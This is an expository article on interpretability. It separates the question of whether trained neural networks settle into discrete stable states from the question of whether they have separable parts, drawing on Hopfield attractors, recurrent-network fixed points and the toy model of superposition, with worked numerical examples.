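# Discrete stable configurations in trained neural networks and the limits of circuit-level descriptions

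## Representations, features and circuits: the terms and the two questions

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which a computer tunes on examples until the function's outputs become useful. Nobody writes the resulting procedure down, so researchers have to work out what a trained network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

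People often confuse two questions about trained networks. The first is whether what a network learns settles into a limited number of distinct, stable states, somewhat like the energy levels of an electron in an atom. The second is whether we can describe a network in terms of well-defined parts when it spreads its information over many components. Both questions involve clean separation, but a network with cleanly separate states does not necessarily have cleanly separate parts.

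### How a network computes and learns

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has weights 0.5 and −3 and a bias of 1. On the inputs 2 and 0, the sum is 2, so the output is 2. On the inputs 2 and 1, the sum is −1, so the output is 0. These outputs are called activations, and the network computes them afresh for every input, while the weights stay fixed once training has ended.

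Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moves each weight a small step downhill. For example, if the loss for a single weight w is (w − 3)², the slope at w = 0 is −6, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, and the next step moves the weight to 1.08. The steps shrink as the slope flattens, and w approaches 3. Training a large network does this for billions of weights at once, normally using a small random batch of examples at each step, which makes the path noisy.

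Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Its layers run in sequence, and each contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a bank of neurons like the one above. Both add their results to the stream, so after the last layer the stream equals the token's starting values plus the outputs of all the attention blocks and MLPs. An attention block consists of several heads, which move information from one token's stream to another's. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the heads in a layer operate independently and that their outputs add up, which is a large part of why researchers hoped to study heads one at a time.

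Two properties of the stream matter for both questions. First, it has no preferred axes. Rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would not change the model's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything. Individual neurons inside an MLP do have a special status, because the ReLU acts on each one separately. Second, many more neurons write to the stream than it has dimensions. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber those dimensions by about a hundred to one.

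### What a network represents, and in what

Distributed representation is the oldest of these terms. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted it with local representation, in which each thing has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many items. In a microwave clock's display, for example, seven bars produce all ten digits, no bar stands for "3", and one broken bar spoils several digits. Hinton and his co-authors still expected specialised regions, with separate modules for very different kinds of content and distributed patterns inside each module. They called this design "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Whether a network counts as distributed can thus depend on the scale at which it is described.

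A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a sentence being in French. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in activation space, the space with one axis for each activation in a layer. A direction is a fixed set of proportions between activations, and the further the activations extend along it, the more strongly the feature is present. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which language models encode words. Subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a result close to the embedding of "queen". The definition of a feature is not settled, however. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions without committing to any. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) accepts any geometric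 structure in activation space, including a curved one, if it both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it.

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but a high-dimensional space has room for many more that are nearly perpendicular. Features represented this way interfere with one another, so each active feature looks like a faint trace of others. Features therefore need to be sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, so that few are active at once. Superposition would explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For large language models it remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues point out, and polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

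If a layer holds features in superposition, inspecting its individual neurons is the wrong way to find them. Researchers instead train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small additional network that approximates the layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For a layer with 768 activations, a dictionary eight times that size contains 6,144 directions. The standard training loss combines the squared reconstruction error with a penalty on the total size of the coefficients that weight the directions. This penalty pushes most of the 6,144 coefficients to zero on any given input.

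A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. Its nodes can be attention heads, MLPs or features, and its edges are the routes by which one node affects another. A circuit's faithfulness is how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything else in the model is removed or neutralised. In a well-known example, two attention heads together continue repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, an earlier head marks each token with the one before it, and a later "induction head" uses the marks to find what followed B last time and predicts C.

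### Removing a part and swapping its contents

Claims about circuits rest on interventions. Ablation removes a component by overwriting its activations, either with zeros or with their average over many inputs. Activation patching overwrites them with the values the same component had on a different input. Usage varies, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats patching as one type of ablation. The distinction still matters because removing a component and changing the information it carries can have different effects.

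Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and the same sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". Our measure is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", which is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −3 on the Colosseum prompt. We then rerun the Colosseum prompt, but give one attention head the activations it had on the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the measure rises from −3 to 2, that head alone has restored 5 of the 7 points between the two runs. If we instead give the head its Colosseum activations during the Eiffel Tower run, the measure may fall only from 4 to 3, because other components supply the same information. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) defines a component's indirect effect as the measure on a normal run minus the measure after the intervention, which in this second case is 4 − 3 = 1.

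So the same head looks decisive in one experiment and nearly dispensable in the other, though neither experiment is in error. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes experiments that show what restores a behaviour from those that show what breaks it. It generally recommends swapping activations between prompts over ablation, partly because swaps tend to keep the model closer to its normal operating conditions. Later layers may never receive an activation of zero in ordinary use, so zeroing a component may do damage more because the value is unusual than because the component is important.

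### Where a network could be discrete

Engineers often quantize a trained network, which means storing its weights in fewer bits to save memory. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, where each stored code has only 16 possible values. The engineer chooses the allowed values and rounds every weight to one of them regardless of what the network has learned, so this number-format quantization is not evidence that learning itself produces separate states. It is also unrelated to the quantization model of learning, which is a theory about skills. Because all digital computers round numbers, only gaps much wider than the rounding count as separation between states.

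Discreteness and stability require different tests. Discreteness can be tested by measuring the same quantity many times and checking whether the values fall into separate groups with little or nothing in between. Stability depends on how the system responds to a disturbance. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight w, and its loss is (w − 1)²(w − 4)². The weight can take any value, but gradient descent with small steps ends at 1 from any start below 2.5 and at 4 from any start above it. A thousand runs from random starts would therefore produce values clustered at 1 and 4, with none in between. If the weight is moved from 4 to 3.5, further training returns it to 4, but if it is moved to 2.2, further training takes it to 1. The starting points that lead to a given end state form that state's basin, and the state is stable only against disturbances that stay within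 its basin.

Claims about discreteness in real networks concern the weights, the activations an input produces, or the list of skills a network has acquired.

For the weights, the test is to train many copies from different random starts and compare the final weights. Different weights can compute the same function, however. For example, a network that multiplies its input first by w₁ and then by w₂ gives the same output for the pairs (1, 6), (2, 3) and (1.5, 4). These pairs lie on a continuous curve and should count as one configuration, as should two transformers that differ only by a rotation of the residual stream. The example also shows two senses of "stable". Moving the weights along the curve leaves the output unchanged, but gradient descent does not restore the original pair. If the weights are pushed off the curve, gradient descent returns them to the curve. The best-known evidence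 for discrete configurations comes from the toy model of superposition, small networks in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues saw training proceed in jumps that reminded them of energy levels. They added that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Unlike weights, activations change with every input. A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself, so one can observe whether they settle into separate patterns. Barez and colleagues describe work from the 1990s that grouped the activations of such networks into a finite set of states and interpreted the network as a simple automaton moving between them. An ordinary transformer does not return to the same layer while it processes a token, so its activations cannot settle in this way. The disturbance test for a transformer is to change an activation slightly and measure the effect on the output. *Characterizing stable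 regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports regions within which small changes barely affect the output, with high sensitivity at the boundaries. Such regions can exist without gaps in the activations themselves, because inputs could fill the space evenly while the output changed only at the boundaries. Any claim of discreteness should therefore specify whether the gaps are in the activations or in the response to them.

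To test whether skills are discrete, one can score a network on many narrow abilities at one point in training. If they are, the scores should cluster near "absent" and near "mastered", with few in between. A skill is stable if it survives further training, including training on other material. Some abilities do appear suddenly. Induction heads, for example, form abruptly during training, and the network's use of earlier text improves sharply at the same time. But the choice of score can itself create a gap, because a pass-or-fail score has only two values even if the underlying ability grew gradually.

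### Two questions, four combinations

The question about states is whether a network's weights, activations or skills fall into separate stable groups. The question about parts is whether a description in terms of features and circuits, each confined to a few components, can account for what the network does. The simple answers to each question are yes and no, and there are examples of all four combinations.

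| | Parts local | Parts spread |
|---|---|---|
| **States discrete** | A layer with one unit per item, in which only the strongest unit stays on | A Hopfield network, a looped network that stores all its memories in the same connections |
| **States continuous** | A curve-detector neuron in an image model, which responds more strongly the better the curve fits | Word embeddings, in which meaning varies by degrees along directions that cut across the coordinates |

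Since no cell is empty, neither answer entails the other. The top right cell matters most here. Hinton and colleagues described memories as stable patterns of activity, each distinct enough to be recovered from a fragment, but they also held that one cannot point to where a particular memory is stored, because every connection helps to store many memories. Anyone who found discrete states in a language model would have to show separately that those states correspond to discrete parts.

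The question about parts applies separately to what a network represents and to what it computes. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studied small transformers on a task with several independent hidden factors, which the models kept in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream. The attention circuits that updated the factors did not have to be separate, because the task constrained only the sum of the heads' contributions. A network can therefore represent factors separately without using separate circuits to update them. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude that networks do not naturally divide into the neurons, heads or layers that engineers build in. Whether features and circuits are better units is still in dispute.

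Having separate states and having separate parts are logically independent, but gradient descent might still tend to produce both together, or one without the other. Finding out which requires measurements on trained networks.

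## Attractors: discrete stable states in networks that run in a loop

Discrete stable states are easiest to look for in a recurrent network, because researchers can let it run and see where it settles. Terms such as "attractor" come from the study of dynamical systems, in which a rule turns the present state into the next one.

The rule that replaces a number x by 1.5x − 0.5x³ has three fixed points, numbers that it leaves unchanged: −1, 0 and 1. Starting from 0.1, applying the rule repeatedly gives 0.15, 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85, 0.97 and approaches 1. Every start between 0 and about 1.7 also leads to 1, and every start between about −1.7 and 0 leads to −1. So 1 and −1 are attractors, and these two ranges lie in their basins. For a rule with one number, a fixed point attracts if the slope of the rule there is between −1 and 1, because small disturbances then shrink. The slope is 0 at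 both attractors and 1.5 at the fixed point 0.

Now add a second number, y, which the rule halves at every step. The point (0, 0) attracts along y and repels along x, which makes it a saddle. If the system starts at (0.000001, 1), y soon shrinks to nearly 0, while x grows by half at each step and takes about 28 steps to reach 0.1. Someone who watched only the first 20 steps would mistake the saddle for an attractor. A state is metastable if the system stays there for a long time but eventually leaves. Noise can also turn an attractor into a metastable state. If every step adds a small random push, a rare run of pushes will eventually carry x from 1 across 0 into the other basin.

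### A memory made of attractors

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a memory built on this principle. In its simplest form, the network has N units, each with the value +1 or −1, and the connection between two units has the same weight in both directions. The units update one at a time in random order. Unit i computes its input hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ, where sⱼ is the value of unit j, and takes the sign of hᵢ as its new value, or keeps its old value if hᵢ is zero. To store a set of patterns, one sets wᵢⱼ to the sum of pᵢpⱼ over all the patterns p, and wᵢᵢ to zero. Two units that have the same value in most patterns therefore have a positive weight between them, which pushes each towards the other's value.

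The network's energy is E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, summed over all i and j. The terms that contain unit i add up to −sᵢhᵢ. A unit flips only when its value and its input have opposite signs, so a flip changes this part of the energy from |hᵢ| to −|hᵢ|, a drop of 2|hᵢ|. No update can raise the energy, and since there are only 2ᴺ states, the network must stop at one where no single flip would lower it further. This argument applies only when the weights between each pair of units are equal in both directions. Hopfield also simulated 30 units with random, unequal weights. Most runs still reached a stable state, but some alternated between two states or wandered within a small region.

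Suppose eight units store pattern one (+ + + + − − − −) and pattern two (+ + − − + + − −). The weight is 1 + 1 = 2 between units 1 and 2, 1 − 1 = 0 between units 1 and 3, and −1 − 1 = −2 between units 1 and 7. Of the 28 connections, 12 are nonzero, and each unit has three of them. In pattern one, unit 1 receives 2 from each of units 2, 7 and 8, a total of 6. Each of the other units also receives a total input of size 6, with the same sign as its stored value.

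If unit 1 is flipped to −, its input is still 6, because that input does not depend on the unit's own value. Its next update therefore returns it to +, which lowers the energy from −12 to −24. No other unit changes while unit 1 is at −. Unit 2, for example, receives −2 + 2 + 2 = 2 and stays at +.

Deleting any single connection reduces the size of the input to each of the two units it joined by at most 2, so at a stored pattern that input falls from 6 to no less than 4. Both patterns remain fixed points, and a flipped unit 1 still returns to its stored value. Only four of the 256 possible states are fixed points: the two patterns and their mirror images, which the storage rule always creates. The states are discrete and stable, but no single connection holds a memory, because the two patterns contribute equally to every nonzero weight.

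This small network has two separate parts, but they do not correspond to its memories. Units 1, 2, 7 and 8 connect only to one another, as do units 3, 4, 5 and 6. The first group has the same values in both patterns and only the second group's values differ, so neither group is the circuit for pattern one. The split occurs because these two patterns are very regular, and random patterns in a larger network would not normally produce it.

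### What happens when the memory is full

Stored patterns interfere with one another. In a network of N units storing n random patterns, a unit's input at any stored pattern is a term of size N − 1 in the correct direction plus interference from the other patterns, typically of size √((n − 1)(N − 1)). For 100 units and 10 patterns, these sizes are 99 and about 30. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, the network almost always recalled 5 patterns exactly. With 15 patterns, about half led to stable states with fewer than five errors, and the rest led to states quite different from the stored patterns. He put the storage limit at about 0.15 patterns per unit.

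In *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) calculated that the limit for very large networks is 0.138 patterns per unit and showed that recall fails abruptly above it. Just below the limit, the network settles into a state with about 1.5% of its units wrong. Above it, the lasting states that resemble stored patterns disappear. An overloaded network therefore loses all its memories, including the old ones, unless it has some way to forget. Recall without a single error has a stricter limit of N/(2 ln N) patterns for N units. A network of 10,000 units can store about 540 patterns under this limit, or roughly 1,380 if a few errors are acceptable. The eight-unit example holds 0.25 patterns per unit only because its two patterns agree in exactly half their units and so hardly interfere.

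Amit and colleagues found that above about 0.05 patterns per unit, jumbled states that resemble none of the patterns have lower energy than the memories. The memories are then only metastable in the presence of noise, but the energy barriers around them grow in proportion to the size of the network, so a large network takes a very long time to leave a memory. A stable state also need not correspond to anything the network has learned. When Hopfield loaded a network of 30 units with 5 patterns, slightly beyond the storage limit, about 10% of runs from random starts ended in a stable state with no obvious meaning.

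A distributed memory does not always tolerate deletion as well as the eight-unit network does. Tamamori (2026), in *Quantization robustness from dense representations of sparse functions*, trained a variant that compares its current state with every stored pattern and holds 300 patterns in 100 units. Rounding its weights to 2 bits, or four possible values, left recall at the stored patterns perfect, but setting the smallest 10% of the weights to zero lowered accuracy markedly. Tamamori attributes the small effect of rounding to the weights having already gathered around two values during training. Although the weights were close to discrete, the information was still spread across them.

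### Attractors without gaps

Some memories, such as an animal's sense of which way it is facing, have to vary smoothly. A continuous attractor is an unbroken line, ring or surface of fixed points. Nearby states move onto it, and states already on it stay where they are. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two units that inhibit each other, in which each unit's activation moves smoothly towards max(0, 1 − the other's activation). Any two non-negative activations that add up to 1 form a fixed point. If a disturbance moves the network from (0.3, 0.7) to (0.4, 0.8), it returns to (0.3, 0.7), but if the disturbance moves it to (0.4, 0.6), it stays there. The network corrects movement off the line but not along it, so the attractor is stable but not discrete.

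Small changes to the weights destroy such lines. If the inhibition becomes 10% stronger, so that each unit moves towards max(0, 1 − 1.1 × the other), only (1, 0) and (0, 1) still attract, and there is a saddle between them near (0.48, 0.48). If it becomes 10% weaker, the only attractor is near (0.53, 0.53). In a six-unit model of the fruit fly's heading system, Ságodi and colleagues found that small random changes to the weights broke a ring of fixed points into between 2 and 12 isolated ones. Imprecise weights alone can therefore produce discrete states, and the number of these states does not show how many things the network represents.

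The old line still affects the dynamics, though. In the two-unit example, movement along it is about twenty times slower than movement towards it. Ságodi and colleagues also trained recurrent networks of 64 to 256 units to keep track of an angle. The most common solution was a slow ring on which stable points alternated with saddles. The networks typically held the angle well over the 256 steps used in training, but over much longer periods the memory drifted to a nearby stable point. Whether such a memory counts as discrete therefore depends on how long one observes it. *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) treats both kinds of attractor as idealisations and suggests that natural nervous systems probably use something in between.

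### Finding the states of a trained network

A network that learns its task from examples has attractors that nobody chose, so researchers have to search for them. Running the network until it stops finds attractors but misses saddles. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) instead searched for points where half the squared speed of the network's state was zero or very small. This finds fixed points of every kind, along with "slow points" where the state barely moves.

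Sussillo and Barak applied the method to a network of 1,000 units trained to store three bits. Each of three inputs occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse. A search from 600 states found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of three bits, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To test what the saddles did, they raised the strength of one pulse in small steps. As the pulse grew stronger, the network's path came closer to a saddle and then crossed over to the next memory.

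The task required eight attractors, although nothing in the network's design specified them. A second network had to report the average of the last two input values, which could be any numbers within a range. It learned a surface of slow points with only two true fixed points. States on this surface drifted noticeably over 1,000 seconds of simulated time, but a trial took only about 30 seconds. In both networks, the states matched what the task required the network to remember. However, the tasks were simple, and the two networks learned by very different methods. Training changed only the output weights of the first network but all the weights of the second.

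A network with a few discrete states should be replaceable by a finite-state machine, which is a list of states with a rule for moving between them. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, tried this on networks that played Atari games. They trained a second, small network to compress the memory activations into a code whose entries were −1, 0 or 1, and to rebuild the activations from that code. They inserted this small network into the loop, so that the game-playing network had to use the rebuilt activations, and did the same for the screen input. Where the score dropped, they usually trained the combined network a little further. Then they listed the codes that occurred during play and merged those that behaved identically.

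For the game of Pong, this reduced 373 codes to 3 states without lowering the score. The next state depended only on what was on the screen, so the network was not using its memory. On six of seven standard test languages made of 0s and 1s, the best extraction recovered the smallest machine known to be correct. In other games the score dropped, from 773 to between 377 and 423 in Breakout and from 1,820 to between 1,040 and 1,430 in Space Invaders. Koul and colleagues traced the loss to rare situations that the code reproduced badly. After clearing the first board in Breakout, for example, the reduced network never pressed the fire button, which is required to continue.

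Even the successful reductions are weaker evidence for discreteness than the eight attractors. The researchers designed the code to take only discrete values, and the number of codes before merging changed with the size of the code. A three-state machine that plays perfect Pong shows that three states are enough to describe the behaviour, but not that the original activations fell into three groups or that the network would return to one of them after a disturbance.

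### What counts as an attractor

Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define an attractor as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The definition assumes that no changing input steers the system. In practice, they look for activity that is confined to a small part of the possible states, returns there after a disturbance, and persists there while the input stays constant. A language model has more than one process to which this test could apply. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, separates three: training, which changes the weights step by step; generation, which adds one token at a time; and the forward pass, which carries activations through the layers.

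Training repeatedly applies an update rule to the weights, so a minimum of the loss can be an attractor, but only if the steps are small enough. Near a minimum with curvature λ, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the distance shrinks only if ηλ is between 0 and 2. The loss (u² − 1)²/4 has curvature 2 at its minima, u = 1 and u = −1. With a step size above 1, neither minimum is an attractor, although both are still the lowest points of the loss. In real training, random batches and a changing step size also change the update rule from step to step. Training can also slow down near saddles, which can cause plateaus in the loss.

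Generation is closer to the loop in a Hopfield network, because the weights stay fixed and each new token becomes part of the next input. Its best-known trap is the repetition loop, in which a model writes the same phrase again and again. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, it may never leave the loop. Random sampling makes the loop metastable. If the repeated token scores 3 points above its closest rival, the odds of picking the rival over it are e^(−3/T), where T is the sampling temperature, which controls randomness. These odds are about 5% at T = 1 and 0.25% at T = 0.5. In twelve loops from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Farid found that the chance of escape followed this exponential form, with slopes 5 to 12% steeper than the score gaps predicted. The gap also widened as a loop went on, before levelling off. The context grows with every token and never returns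 to an earlier state, so "attractor" here describes only the most recent tokens. Because text is made of separate tokens, separate loops are not evidence that the activations behind them fall into separate groups.

The forward pass fits the definition least well. It stops after between 6 and about 100 layers, each with its own weights, so it has no long-run behavior. One layer can halve a disturbance and the next can triple it, leaving it larger than it started. Some proofs show that the activations of different tokens gather into clusters with depth, but only in simplified models that apply the same attention rule indefinitely. Farid measured how closely the tokens' activations point in the same direction across the 12 blocks of GPT-2, on a scale from 0 to 1. With random weights, the value rose from 0.19 to 0.80, much as the simplified models predict. In the trained model, it began at 0.81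 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87.

To define attractors in a language model's activations, one has to either add a loop, for instance by feeding the model's output back in as its next input, or define them over a fixed number of layers. If a small change to an activation fades before the output, this shows that the later layers are insensitive to the change, but not that a repeated process would return the activation to its original value.

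## Discrete arrangements of features in superposition

Training can also settle into discrete configurations of the weights, as in the toy model Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition. The model is small enough that we can check much of its behaviour by hand.

### The toy model

The network compresses n features into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then rebuilds all n features from them. Each input x is a list with one entry per feature. An entry is zero with probability 1 − p and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so features are sparse when p is small.

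The network first computes h = Wx, where column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i, and then x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Before the bias and the ReLU are applied, output i is ‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ plus interference from the other features, Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ. The loss is Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)², averaged over inputs, where the importance Iᵢ weights the error on feature i.

Representing one more feature lowers the loss on that feature but may add interference to others. Without the ReLU, representing an extra feature never lowers the total loss once the dimensions are full, so the best linear network gives the m most important features one dimension each and ignores the rest. The ReLU can make an extra feature worth representing because it removes some of the interference. If only feature j is active and Wᵢ·Wⱼ is negative, the ReLU sets output i to zero, which is correct. A negative bias can remove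 small positive interference in the same way. Most of the remaining loss from interference comes from inputs with several active features, which are rare when p is small.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, in which each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the networks stored the five most important ones, as a linear network would. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them in shared dimensions, and the less important features were the first to share.

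### Two features in one dimension

Suppose there are two equally important features and only one dimension, so that W is a pair of numbers. The network can drop feature 2 by setting W = [1, 0]. It then reproduces feature 1 exactly, and the best constant output for feature 2 is its mean, p/2. The loss is the variance of feature 2, which is p/3 − p²/4 because its average square is p/3.

The other option is to point the features in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and zero bias. The outputs are then ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are correct. If both are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. For example, if x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is too low by 0.3. Both features are active with probability p², and the square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so the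 expected squared error summed over both outputs is p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.031 from dropping a feature and 0.003 from the opposed pair. At p = 1, dropping a feature gives 0.083 and the opposed pair gives 0.333. The two curves cross where p/3 − p²/4 = p²/3, which gives p = 4/7. Without the ReLU they would never cross. Each output would be wrong by the full value of the other feature, and even with the best biases the opposed pair would have exactly twice the loss of dropping a feature.

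Each configuration's loss changes smoothly with p, but the second weight of the better configuration jumps from −1 to 0 as p rises past 4/7. The lowest achievable loss is continuous at that point, but its slope drops abruptly from 8/21 to 1/21. Physicists call this kind of switch a first-order phase change.

The crossing depends on the relative importance of the two features. If feature 1 has importance 1 and feature 2 has a lower importance I, the same calculation gives a crossing at p = 2I/(1 + 2.5I). When I is 0.1, feature 2 is worth storing only if p is below 0.16.

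This calculation compares only two fixed configurations, and a choice between two fixed options always produces a jump. A small positive bias would reduce the opposed pair's loss, since its outputs are sometimes too low and never too high. An intermediate arrangement might also have a lower loss than either configuration near the point where their losses cross, which would smooth out the change. Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 down to 0.01, trained ten networks at each setting, and averaged the results after discarding the worst network. The boundaries between ignoring the extra feature, storing it in an opposed pair and giving it the whole dimension were sharp in these trained networks too.

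A list of candidate arrangements can also omit a good one. For three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues compared four arrangements. None of them placed all three features in a triangle, although larger trained networks do contain triangles.

### What fraction of a dimension a feature gets

To describe larger networks, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of feature i as

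Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature. The denominator measures how much all the features together extend along its direction. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and a dropped feature counts as 0.

For vectors of length 1, each term in the denominator is the squared cosine of an angle:

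| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Denominator | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed pair | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 × 1/4 = 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 1 + 3 × 1/9 = 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 5/2 | 2/5 |

In every row, the dimensionality is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. The squared projections of k unit vectors onto m perpendicular axes add up to k, because each vector contributes its squared length, which is 1. If the vectors are evenly spread, every direction receives the same share, k/m. This share is the denominator in the formula for dimensionality, so the dimensionality is m/k. Fractions such as 2/5 therefore follow from counting the dimensions and features in any evenly spread group, but this doesn't explain why training produces small, evenly spread groups.

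However, the fraction does not identify the arrangement, because a continuous range of arrangements can share one value of D. For example, four unit vectors in a plane at 0°, 90°, 20° and 110° all have a dimensionality of 1/2, although no two of them are opposed. Rotating the second pair together by any angle leaves all four dimensionalities at 1/2, because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1.

In the main experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The dimensionalities of the features clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5, 3/8 and 0. They matched 3/8 to a shape not in the table, the square antiprism, which is a cube with one face turned by 45°. Opposed pairs dominated over a wide range of sparsity. A network made up entirely of such pairs represents 60 features in its 30 dimensions and drops the other 340.

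The 30 dimensions also divided into smaller spaces at right angles to one another. Five points spread over a sphere, for example, form a triangle around the equator and an opposed pair at the poles. Because the triangle and the pair do not interfere with each other, Elhage and colleagues found features at 2/3 for the triangle and 1/2 for the pair, rather than the 3/5 suggested by counting all five as one group in three dimensions. They suggest that this split may lower the loss, since interference from many features at once could raise it sharply.

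In this network, the discrete configurations have separable parts, because each group of features has its own subspace. But the features inside a group still share dimensions, and a single entry of h need not belong to just one group. The researchers also built the features into the data and knew which column of W belonged to each, so they did not have to discover what the features were.

### Which shapes are isolated

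Showing that a configuration is discrete requires showing that every small change to it, apart from a symmetry, raises the loss. Clusters in a plot show only that certain values are common. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) worked this out for two dimensions, in the limit where features are so sparse that exactly one is active on each input. The loss has an exact formula in that limit.

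Regular polygons with four to eight corners are proven critical points of the loss, where its gradient is zero. A critical point can be a minimum, a saddle or part of a flat region. If the network has five to eight features and uses all of them, the regular polygon is an isolated minimum up to rotation.

In the regular pentagon, each column of W has length 1.17 and each bias is −0.28. When a feature has the value x, its two neighbours receive 0.42x − 0.28, which the ReLU turns into zero unless x exceeds two-thirds. The bias also lowers the feature's own output to 1.37x − 0.28, so the network outputs zero for values below about 0.21. Having columns longer than 1 partly offsets this reduction.

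The usual second-derivative test for a minimum does not apply to the square, because the curvature of the loss there depends on the direction of approach. The square is still a global minimum, because with four features, unit lengths and zero biases it reproduces every input exactly. It is also isolated, because four directions in a plane can avoid acute angles only if all the gaps are exactly 90°.

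With three features in the plane, the optimal arrangements are no longer discrete when only one feature is active at a time. Any three unit vectors with no acute angle between them give zero loss. The angles between neighboring vectors can be 120°, 120° and 120°, or 90°, 90° and 180°, or anything in between. Inputs with two active features make the losses of these arrangements differ, but only slightly when features are sparse. For small p and zero biases, the 120° arrangement has a loss of about 3p²/8, while an opposed pair with the third feature at right angles has a loss of about p²/3.

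Flat directions can also appear when a network leaves a feature unused. Suppose five of six features form a pentagon and the sixth has a negative bias, so its output is always zero. Its bias can then take any negative value, and its column can be any sufficiently short vector, without changing the loss, so three of the network's 18 parameters can vary while the pentagon stays fixed. Chen and colleagues found no flat directions other than rotation when the sixth bias is instead 1/12, the average value of the feature.

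For six features, the losses are 0.0687 for the pentagon with a silent sixth output, 0.0618 for the pentagon with the average output, and 0.0482 for the hexagon. The hexagon and the pentagon with the average output are both isolated minima, so the same data allow at least two stable configurations with different losses. The possible polygons also seem to be limited. Chen and colleagues checked every number of features from 9 to 203 that is not a multiple of 4 and found no regular polygon of the kind they studied that used all the features. For multiples of 4, they conjecture that such polygons exist.

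These configurations are discrete only if rotated copies count as the same configuration. Rotating every column of W by the same angle leaves WᵀW, and therefore every output, unchanged, so each polygon corresponds to a circle of weight settings with equal loss. If one trained a thousand models that formed pentagons and plotted a single weight from each, the values would spread continuously between −1.17 and 1.17. The discreteness appears only in quantities that rotation doesn't change, such as the angles between columns. In 30 dimensions, the whole arrangement can be rotated in 435 independent ways.

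Five features can be arranged around a pentagon in 12 distinct orders, not counting rotations and reflections. If the features are identical, all 12 orders have the same loss, but exchanging features to get from one order to another changes the function the network computes, because different pairs of features interfere. Two trained networks can therefore arrange their features in the same shape but with different features next to each other.

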